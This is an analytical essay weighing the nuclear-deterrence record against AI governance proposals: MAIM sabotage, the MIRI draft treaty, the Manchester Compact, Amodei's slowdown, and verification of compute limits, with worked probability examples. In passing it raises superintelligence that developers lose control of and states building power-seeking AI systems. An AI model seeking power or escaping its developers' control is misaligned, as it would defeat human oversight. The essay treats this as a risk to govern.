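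A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, while progress towards superintelligence may come in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI abilities tend to advance together. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, so a developer can approach the red line without aiming for it. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and foreign intelligence services know even less.

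Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* compares this with the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949. American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples over the following days and weeks, yet some senior American officials still refused to believe their monopoly had ended. Nobody will have a comparable way to detect the first superintelligence when it appears.

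Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without precise ones. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. This example has the same weakness as the nuclear record, because the grid may have survived for other reasons. A vague threat can deter a blackout because both sides would know that one had happened, but a recursion inside a rival's data centre might stay secret.

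Abecassis also sees a circular argument in the plan. States would use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but they need something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with ordinary espionage and build towards formal checks. That would solve the problem only if espionage is good enough at the start to tell states when to act on the threat.

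**The ability to wait.** *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for the prize that would tempt a state to strike first in a nuclear standoff. If *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* the cost of the nuclear war that follows if it does not, and *I* the cost of striking, the prize must be worth at least

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Suppose that *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. If a first strike has a 90% chance of success, a prize worth about 12 is enough to justify it. If submarines and hidden missiles cut that chance to 10%, the prize must be worth 910. Survivable forces therefore make waiting a much better choice than striking. MAIM offers no such protection to a state that waits, because a rival with superintelligence might leave it no way to respond.

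However, it is uncertain whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. Delaney points out that a state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attacker who disabled most of its warheads could still face dozens. If China's nuclear forces would survive an attack aided by superintelligence, China has less reason to sabotage American AI. If they would not, China cannot use the long success of the threat of nuclear retaliation to predict what will happen once superintelligence exists.

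Nuclear weapons also protect the data centres that MAIM puts at risk. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and they think fear of escalation could deter China from sabotage. So the more someone trusts nuclear deterrence, the more reason they have to doubt that one nuclear power would openly attack another's AI projects. Starting with small covert acts makes the first step of an escalation ladder more credible, but it doesn't make an open attack at the end more credible.

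Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker but admits that this is a simplification, because private companies make many key decisions about AI. Washington would probably take more control once sabotage began. Abecassis suggests that governments might let their companies press ahead for fear that any interference would make them lose the race. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. MAIM between Washington and Beijing would not remove that danger.

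Governments had years to adapt to nuclear weapons, yet most of the safeguards came after 1962. Abecassis worries that a recursion could be over before rivals noticed and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a recursion would take months to years according to most projections, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if necessary.

Delaney's account implies that MAIM can work only if AI advances at a moderate speed. If AI advances too quickly, rivals will not see the danger in time. If it advances too slowly, nobody will gain a decisive lead and rivals will have no reason for sabotage. Mazarr expects slow progress, with superintelligence arriving through "a thousand incremental steps" and at different times in different fields.

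*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers advance without the huge data centres that sabotage would target. Sabotage could then slow progress but not stop it. A nuclear bomb, in contrast, still requires enriched uranium or plutonium eighty years after Hiroshima. The objection has less force if MAIM is temporary, and Hendrycks and Khoja want it to last only for some years, until states can build a more verifiable system. Someone still has to plan the move to that system.

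### Whether the threat would deter anyone

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 RAND essay, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr question whether a state threatened with attack would halt its AI programme. The state would lose the programme whether it halted or carried on and was attacked, so it may as well carry on. They also doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

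Abecassis explains the same difficulty with a standard distinction in deterrence theory. *Deterrence by denial* persuades a rival that its attempt will fail, while *deterrence by punishment* persuades the rival that even success would leave it worse off. MAIM relies mainly on denial, but Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually cause only delay. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model, for example, and even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both kept going at a slower pace.

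A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, that a ruined programme costs it 5, and that sabotage succeeds with probability *s*. The expected value of racing is

(1 − *s*) × 100 − 5*s*

Racing is worthwhile unless *s* is above about 95%. If rivals also inflict damage elsewhere, so that failure means a loss of 100 for the state, racing is worthwhile only while *s* is below 50%. Punishment therefore makes up for unreliable sabotage, but it does so by threatening a much larger conflict. Abecassis allows that cautious leaders might hold back at a lower value of *s* than the calculation implies. Leaders might also take a bigger gamble if they believed their country's survival depended on it.

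Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend money and time on protection, and it would reveal its intentions by refusing all demands for openness. It might avoid the most dangerous methods if rivals tied their threats to those. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would continue whatever the consequences. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race and learn about a rival, but MAD is famous for the stronger claim that the threat prevented the act altogether.

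In newer models, states can influence the decision to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives each of two states a choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and works out how large the losses must be before a given combination of choices serves both states' interests.

The payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* can illustrate such thresholds, although the paper uses the numbers only to rank outcomes. In the usual picture of the race, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Suppose sabotage subtracts a fixed amount from the payoff of any state that races. If both states are holding back, a loss of more than 1 keeps them there, because racing alone would bring less than 3. If both are already racing, the loss must be more than 2 before either would stop on its own. On these assumptions, preserving restraint takes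 a smaller threat of sabotage than ending a race that has begun.

### Acting on a false alarm

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's most serious objection concerns misperception. They argue that each side would watch the other's AI projects with near-paranoid intensity, without knowing when the critical moment had come, and they fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise finds that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

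*Against racing to AGI* describes how a mistake could lead to war. As AI projects become more valuable, their owners will protect them better, perhaps with help from the AI systems themselves. Covert options may then stop working, leaving only missiles. A state convinced that a rival was training a dangerous system at a hidden site could fire on a data centre that contained no such system. The paper also warns, using a phrase from the Cuban missile crisis, that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it, so a government that had not understood the threat could set off a crisis unintentionally.

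Hendrycks and Khoja do not deny these dangers, but they argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would threaten peace in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least adds warnings, graduated responses and inspections. *Against racing to AGI* partly agrees, accepting that an uncontrolled race would also raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but it leaves open which risk is higher.

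The reply is strong if the only alternative is an uncontrolled race, but weaker against plans that would make states less afraid of each other's progress. It also omits the effect that MAIM itself would have on norms. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments now see training an AI model as normal and a missile strike on a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage to become more accepted as a form of self-defence. That would make threats more credible, but it would also remove one reason to hesitate during a false alarm.

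A false alarm matters more if leaders cannot wait before acting. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival is about to begin a recursion in 5% of years. Intelligence services detect 90% of the real cases and raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. They will sound an alarm in 14% of years, and only about a third of the alarms (0.045 / 0.14) will be real.

Suppose that domination by a rival would do a state 100 units of harm, and that sabotaging the rival, including the risk of war, would do it 20. Leaders who want to limit the harm should choose sabotage whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeds 20%. In this example, they would act on every alarm and be wrong about two times in three. If the state could still respond effectively later, waiting might do only 10 units of harm even when the alarm was real. Sabotage would then never make sense, however convincing the alarm.

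During the false alarm of June 1980, American officers could wait a few minutes for a sensor check. A comparable check on a secret AI project might take weeks of espionage, and leaders might think they were losing their chance to stop the project in the meantime. Schelling's standard is whether a wrong belief forces leaders to act, and by that standard MAIM without good inspections is prone to accidental conflict.

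Graduated responses reduce the damage from a mistake but may increase the number of mistakes. If using the lowest rung means a loss of only 2, leaders in the example should use it whenever they see more than a 2% chance of real danger. Rivals would then suffer frequent small attacks, many of them unjustified, and each could start a new dispute.

### The 2026 debate over the analogy

By autumn 2026, specialists in nuclear policy were questioning the comparison behind MAIM. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks that the nuclear analogy for AI has prevailed over at least fifty others, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials, and is misdirecting policy. Gibbons still finds the analogy helpful for drawing attention to how much responsibility rests with single individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies can decide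 almost alone to release a powerful model.

A nuclear launch could kill millions of people within half an hour, whereas a released model does its damage later, through the many people who misuse it. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay, according to which nothing in the nuclear world is comparable to the public release of such a capability. MAIM offers little protection against this danger, because sabotage can interrupt a project but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

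In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. Their argument is about governance in general, but it is also relevant to MAIM. Deterrence includes a promise as well as a threat, because a state that holds back must be able to trust that its rival will do the same. A government that cannot restrain its own companies cannot make that promise convincingly.

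Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, is more hopeful about applying lessons from nuclear verification to AI. One lesson in the paper is to avoid worst-case thinking. MAIM encourages such thinking, because leaders who fear they will soon be powerless have good reason to assume the worst about any doubtful report.

Other writers still see value in the comparison. The Modern War Institute considers nuclear deterrence theory unrivalled on mutual vulnerability and escalation, but recommends using it selectively. The dispute over MAIM remains open, and in October *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cited Abecassis and the original proposal as "different views".

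### What each verdict implies for MAIM

Under the design verdict, MAIM deserves trust only as far as it shares the causes of nuclear restraint. If the main cause was the threat of retaliation, the nuclear record gives MAIM weak support, because MAIM relies on sabotage instead, and the threat of nuclear retaliation might deter that sabotage. If it was a norm against nuclear use, MAIM has the opposite effect, because it makes attacks more acceptable. If it was institutions, there is reason to support MAIM's proposals for talks and inspections, but those could exist without the sabotage.

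MAIM fits best with the idea that fear of losing control kept the peace. A state can avoid the danger of a clash over AI by not racing, and a danger that can be avoided in this way can sustain a regime. In Schram's model, however, a defender gives way if the risk of catastrophe in a fight is too high. The saboteur is the defender in MAIM, and if it thinks an attack on a data centre could easily lead to nuclear war, it may let its rival go ahead.

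MAIM looks riskier if nuclear deterrence survived by luck than if it survived by design. If nuclear deterrence had a 2% risk of failing each year, as in the illustrative luck case, a perfect copy of it would have an 18% chance of failing within ten years. At the design case's yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance would be about 1%. MAIM is more dangerous than a perfect copy, mainly because it pushes leaders to act on false alarms that they could wait out under nuclear deterrence. So if nuclear deterrence needed luck, MAIM would need more. Its only offsetting advantage is that it need not last as long.

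A planner who reaches this conclusion still has to choose a policy, and the view that luck explains nuclear survival weakens the case for the alternatives too. An uncontrolled race would produce frightening crises with no agreed way to handle them. Treaties, which the next section examines, can also fail in a crisis.

Under Mazarr's alternative, *Resilient Equilibrium*, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence about AI, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and prepare its society to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes a more resilient AI sector, inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War.

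Both plans draw on the same Cold War record as MAIM, so anyone who attributes nuclear survival to luck should trust them less too. But that explanation weakens them less than it weakens MAIM, because they try to restore states' ability to wait. A state that expects to withstand a rival's breakthrough does not have to decide within days whether a report is true.

Mazarr's plan to hide, disperse and protect AI facilities has weaknesses too. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden and heavily protected race would cause panic. Resilience may also be useless if superintelligence is as decisive as they fear, or if its developers lose control of it. Mazarr's plan is safer if progress is gradual, while MAIM makes more sense if one project could overwhelm everyone else. Nuclear history cannot settle that disagreement, which is about what AI will be able to do.

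Delaney shows that the choice also depends on beliefs about AI safety and the long-term effects of nuclear war. Someone who thinks developers will almost certainly fail to make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept a serious risk of war to get one, but someone who thinks they will probably succeed, or that a nuclear war would ruin humanity's long-term future, might not. *Against racing to AGI* adds that MAIM could either improve or reduce safety. It would give researchers more time, but it might also encourage states to build AI systems that seek power over their rivals.

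The nuclear record is evidence about only one of these judgements, the risk that a confrontation between nuclear powers ends in war. Delaney therefore looks for measures that make sense whichever side is right, including research on how to verify an agreement. Better verification would help MAIM most at its weakest point, because leaders could check an alarm before acting on it.

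## Judging AI agreements, inspections and slowdowns by the nuclear record

Agreements between states could let rivals see enough of each other's work to hold back without fear. Such agreements have closer nuclear precedents than sabotage does, including several that failed.

### A treaty, a compact and a slowdown

The most demanding current proposal is the draft treaty that researchers at MIRI published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. It measures computation in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, and sets these main limits:

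- Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP in a training run, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip from Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Members must stop research that would make general AI systems more capable.

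The United States and China would govern the treaty through a council that acts by consensus. The draft concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist.

In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham calls for a "Manchester Compact", an agreement on principles, under Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. The compact has four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands. The UK's AI Security Institute will publish draft standards, but the announcement names no inspectorate or penalties. Britain will seek this agreement before introducing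 a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The third proposal is a slowdown that starts with companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable but thinks developers need to slow down. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with access like that of employees. A "speed limit" would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself is trying a 14-day wait. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

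The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median estimates with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of fastest progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
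| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027, for every improvement to a model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown lasting years would probably need China's agreement.

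### Which nuclear precedents they rely on

The MIRI draft is closest in ambition to the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have given up its own bombs only once the controls were working, and no state could have used its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and inspections afterwards. It abstained when the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted at the end of the year, and the plan was never adopted.

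Studies in Hatz's review attribute the failure to Cold War tensions, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. According to one, the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later because the superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of the bomb. Perhaps no terms would have worked in 1946. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko, whom Robichaud quotes in Asterisk, was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

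MIRI's draft avoids the feature that the Soviets most resented by giving China an equal seat on the council and requiring the United States to give up its lead in AI. The drawback is that each founder has a veto. The council approves short-notice "challenge inspections", so either founder could apparently block one at its own sites, which is the kind of escape that Baruch wanted to rule out. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting each country's own intelligence gathering. A refusal would also be evidence in itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors could presume that an uncooperative state is cheating, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation.

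The draft also borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but would have to work much better. People call that treaty a success, although India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have all built nuclear weapons since it took effect in 1970, an average of one country every 14 years. The MIRI researchers think a single superintelligence built anywhere could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by their standard an AI treaty with the same record would have failed four times.

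The Manchester Compact relies on principles coming first and inspectors later, and there is good precedent for that. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. But the Biological Weapons Convention has gone more than fifty years without inspectors.

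The nearest precedent for a slowdown is a pause in nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958, with no treaty and no inspectors. France, which had not promised to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a series that included the largest nuclear explosion ever, and the United States followed within about two weeks. The pause had lasted almost three years, and the three governments went on to sign a partial test ban in 1963. If one AI company slows down alone, its competitors are free to continue from the start, as France was. Amodei therefore also wants the United States to coordinate with China, and welcomes White House steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents to Beijing.

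### What nuclear inspectors found and missed

IAEA inspections begin with each state declaring how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and leave cameras and seals behind. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so its accounts have to be accurate to a few kilograms. Inspectors under the American–Soviet missile treaties had a simpler job, mostly counting missiles and measuring their length, on between 10 and 28 visits a year. A network of about 300 sensor stations monitors for nuclear tests by detecting shock waves and radioactive particles. It picked up all six of North Korea's known tests.

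IAEA inspections have worked well at declared sites. According to Baker, no state is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under the agency's comprehensive inspections. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that those inspections missed. The IAEA also failed to notice weapons-related research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea. North Korea was a partial success, because the first inspections there showed that it had processed more plutonium than it admitted.

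Iraq came close enough to a bomb that governments gave the IAEA stronger powers in the 1990s. Under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, states report more of their activities and inspectors can visit a wide range of sites at 24 hours' notice. Baker finds no major known failure of this system, but it has been tested very little. The only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under it is Iran, which denies wanting a bomb. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three suspect sites there, though it is unclear how long the activity had gone on. If Iran counts as one success in one trial, the rule that Littlewood and Strigini give for such records would support only a two-in-three chance of success next time. The IAEA is cautious too, and for 2021 it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under the stronger system had undeclared nuclear activities.

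### Counting chips instead of plutonium

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that nuclear verification works because it relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm, and the methods for reading a model's inner workings are still immature. This is a serious problem for the first guardrail of the Manchester Compact, which would require someone to judge whether AI "does what we want". The MIRI draft mostly avoids the problem by limiting chips and computation, much as the IAEA counts kilograms of plutonium and does not try to judge intentions.

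*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) splits verifying such limits into three tasks: controlling the chips that inspectors know about, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

Inspectors could control known chips in many ways. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A cheat could probably get round the first three, which are technical, until researchers have done much more work on them. The other three need little preparation.

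*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a network tap for a data centre's external cables. The tap gives inspectors only short digital fingerprints of all the traffic, which protects trade secrets. Inspectors can later pick records at random and ask the operator to show, in a secure facility, that its declared work matches them. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. The tap would not help inspectors find undeclared data centres.

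New AI chips are also fairly easy to track at present, as bomb-grade material is. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, three companies make the specialised memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

Hidden chips are the weak point of AI inspections, as hidden facilities were for the IAEA. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for even after further work. Satellites can reliably spot data centres with the equivalent of at least 10,000 H100 chips by their cooling equipment, but a cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container.

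How much this matters depends on what a hidden cluster could do. The table shows how long a cluster of each size would take to complete a training run if its chips ran at 40% of their top speed. Two of the rival treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their ban at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft.

| H100s or equivalent | Chance of finding it from the outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
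|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Practically none | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | Very low | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Low | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | High, unless the owner hides it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | High, and hard to hide | 7 hours | 10 months |

A state could therefore break the MIRI limit with a month-long training run on 1,000 chips. The chips would cost about $30 million at 2025 prices, and satellites would probably not detect them. With today's methods, that run would produce a model no better than existing ones. To reach 10^27 FLOP within a year, the state would need a cluster that is very hard to hide.

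Better algorithms weaken that protection. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, but research is much harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models took fewer than eight H100s to develop. The draft would let anyone own up to 16 without monitoring. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with research limits, and the main ones for detecting covert projects involve watching or questioning people.

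### Secret defection

The standard objection to an AI treaty is that one member would carry on in secret while the others stopped, and would win. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a major power will sometimes break a treaty in secret. This can happen even when a treaty includes inspections. Twenty-six years after the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a missile it banned. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate in that case, but one illegal type of missile did not decide who dominated the world, as a secret superintelligence might.

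The reply is that cheating in secret is slow when most people comply, which gives inspectors more time. Scher estimates informally that making frontier AI research illegal would cut the worldwide effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most companies, investors and researchers obey the law. Suppose a dangerous system needs one more year of work at the old pace, effort falls to 10%, and progress falls in proportion. The work then takes ten years. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the project in any given year, they have a 65% chance of finding it before it finishes, compared with 10% if the work had taken one year.

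This works better against scattered researchers than against a determined government, which can exempt its own scientists from the law and give them all the chips they need. The best source on a state project may be someone inside it. Scher suggests large rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. If 100 people know about a project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If AI systems do most of the research and only ten people know, the chance falls below 10%. Automating AI research therefore makes a treaty more urgent while weakening one of the better ways to enforce it.

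Detecting a violation is only useful if someone then stops it. In 1992 inspectors detected North Korea's false declaration, but diplomacy failed and the country tested a bomb in 2006. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site, with no right of refusal, but none has ever done so. Under the MIRI draft, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the offending project by other means. At that point the treaty relies on the same threat as MAIM, though its members would have had more chances to check whether the alarm was real.

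### How long the agreement has to last

An agreement that fails after fifty years may still have done its job, if people needed it for only ten. The compounding formula gives the chance that a regime fails within a given period:

| Yearly chance of failure | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

Planners can also choose how long a regime should last and calculate the highest yearly risk of failure that would allow it. For a 90% chance of survival, that risk is about 1% over ten years and about 0.2% over fifty. No constant risk above zero is low enough for a permanent regime, so a holding arrangement with a planned end can be much less reliable and still be good enough.

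Nobody knows in advance when an AI regime will stop being necessary. Suppose that each year there is a chance *h* that the need for it ends, for example because researchers learn to make superintelligence safe, and a chance *p* that the regime fails first. The chance of reaching the exit is then approximately

*h* / (*h* + *p*)

If *h* is 5% and *p* is 1%, the regime has about an 83% chance of succeeding. Doubling *h* or halving *p* raises that to 91%, so work on the exit is worth as much as work on the regime itself. A plan with no exit has an *h* of zero, so it eventually fails however good its inspectors are.

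The formula treats both chances as constant, so it understates the risk of failure for a treaty that better algorithms are steadily weakening. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and grows by a tenth each year, the chance of failure within twenty years is 44% instead of 18%. Amodei objects to treating AI risk as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because developers' choices change the odds. Treaty members could likewise lower the risk by improving inspections, or raise it by letting unmonitored chips accumulate.

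A plan needs to specify what must change before it ends and who will decide whether that has happened, because the danger may outlast a fixed term. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, but the danger remained when that term ended in 1995, and the members extended the treaty indefinitely. MIRI's draft suggests several conditions for ending its plan, including a field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving problems, agreement among experts on which methods work, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions are sensible but loose. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States and China would both have to agree that the conditions had been met, at a time when one of them might expect to win a renewed race. They would find it easier to agree on a test before either knew which country it would favour.

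The Manchester Compact has no end date because its principle is that humans must "always" retain control. Having no end date is reasonable for a principle, but any inspections based on it would have to meet the standard for permanent regimes unless researchers found a way to make control easy.

Amodei's slowdown has the opposite problem. It is short enough to survive a high yearly risk of failure, but it may end before researchers learn to make superintelligence safe. Two extra months raise their chance of success by less than one percentage point if they have a 5% chance of succeeding each year, and by about 11 points if they have a 50% chance. Lifland does not think the solution is just a year or two away, even with AI speeding up the research, while Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Much of their disagreement over how long to slow down is therefore about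 how fast safety research can go, and nuclear history offers no evidence on that.

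## Setting a level of confidence in an AI regime

The chance that an AI regime will hold depends on how dangerous the nuclear peace was, how likely its cause is to carry over to AI, and how fast the regime would fail if that cause did not carry over. The running example can combine the three. All its inputs are illustrative, and readers should replace them with their own.

### The carry-over calculation

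Suppose an AI regime must hold for 15 years. If whatever kept the nuclear peace also works for AI, the regime fails at the nuclear rate, which is 0.1% a year if design kept the peace and 2% a year if luck did. If it doesn't work for AI, the regime fails at 10% a year. In the luck case, carrying over to AI means only that the regime has the same 2% annual risk, so it could still fail even though the nuclear peace held.

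1. *Work out the chance of 15 years without failure at each rate.* It is 0.999^15, or 98.5%, at the design rate, 0.98^15, or 73.9%, at the luck rate, and 0.9^15, or 20.6%, without carry-over.
2. *Choose a probability of carry-over.* Start with 30%, which leaves 70% for no carry-over.
3. *Combine them under design.* 0.3 × 0.985 + 0.7 × 0.206 = 0.4397, or about 44%.
4. *Do the same under luck.* 0.3 × 0.739 + 0.7 × 0.206 = 0.3659, or about 37%.
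5. *Weight the two results by the probability of each verdict.* With an 80% chance of design, the answer is 0.8 × 0.4397 + 0.2 × 0.3659, or about 42%.

The table repeats steps 3 and 4 for other probabilities of carry-over.

| Chance of carry-over | Regime holds, under design | Regime holds, under luck | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 21% | 0 points |
| 30% | 44% | 37% | 7 points |
| 90% | 91% | 69% | 22 points |
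| 100% | 99% | 74% | 25 points |

The nuclear rate is relevant to an AI regime only if the nuclear mechanism carries over, so settling whether nuclear survival was due to design or luck would make a difference of 7 points to the confidence of a planner who gives carry-over a 30% chance, and 22 points to that of one who gives it 90%.

Planners should average the chances of surviving, not the yearly risks. With a 30% chance of carry-over under design, the regime has a 44% chance of holding for 15 years. Averaging the yearly risks gives about 7%, and compounding that gives only a 34% chance. That figure is too low because the regime's risk is either low throughout or high throughout, and nearly all the chance of lasting comes from the low-risk case.

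The example also uses the same probability of carry-over under both verdicts, which may be wrong. Suppose design means submarines that can survive a first strike, which have no obvious AI equivalent, while luck means ordinary caution that sometimes fails. A planner might then give carry-over a 30% chance under design and 60% under luck. The regime's chance of holding would be 44% under design and 53% under luck, so proof that nuclear deterrence was well designed should make this planner less confident that the AI regime will hold.

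### Changing the inputs

The 10% failure rate is the least certain input, because it describes a regime that lacks whatever made its model work.

| Yearly failure rate without carry-over | 30% carry-over: design / luck | 90% carry-over: design / luck |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 81% / 74% | 96% / 74% |
| 5% | 62% / 55% | 93% / 71% |
| 10% | 44% / 37% | 91% / 69% |
| 20% | 32% / 25% | 89% / 67% |

Changing the rate that applies without carry-over can move the result by almost 50 points when carry-over is unlikely, but by only 7 when it is likely. It does not change the gap between the design and luck verdicts, which is 7 or 22 points in every row, because the rate is the same under both.

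The next table uses the probabilities of design from earlier sections, again with a 10% failure rate. The absence of war alone gave 80%. Treating one past crisis as a coin toss lowered that to 44%, and reading the close calls as signs of a robust system raised it to 89%.

| Probability of design | 30% carry-over | 60% carry-over | 90% carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 40% | 59% | 78% |
| 80% | 42% | 64% | 86% |
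| 89% | 43% | 66% | 88% |

The full range of positions on close calls changes the answer by 3 points in the first column and 10 in the last, while moving across a row changes it by around 40.

A planner can also start from a target level of confidence and work out the chance of carry-over it requires. An 80% chance that the regime holds for 15 years requires an 81% chance of carry-over if the probability of design is 80%, or 93% if it is 44%. A planner who is certain of the luck verdict cannot reach 80%, because even perfect carry-over gives only a 74% chance.

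### Trying the method on a known case

In 1922 a planner could have cited the Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817 as a precedent for the Washington Naval Treaty. The agreement limited American and British warships on the Great Lakes and had largely held for a century. If the planner had assumed a failure rate of 0.1% a year and ignored carry-over, they would have given the new treaty a 98.5% chance of lasting 15 years, but its limits lapsed just under 15 years after it was signed.

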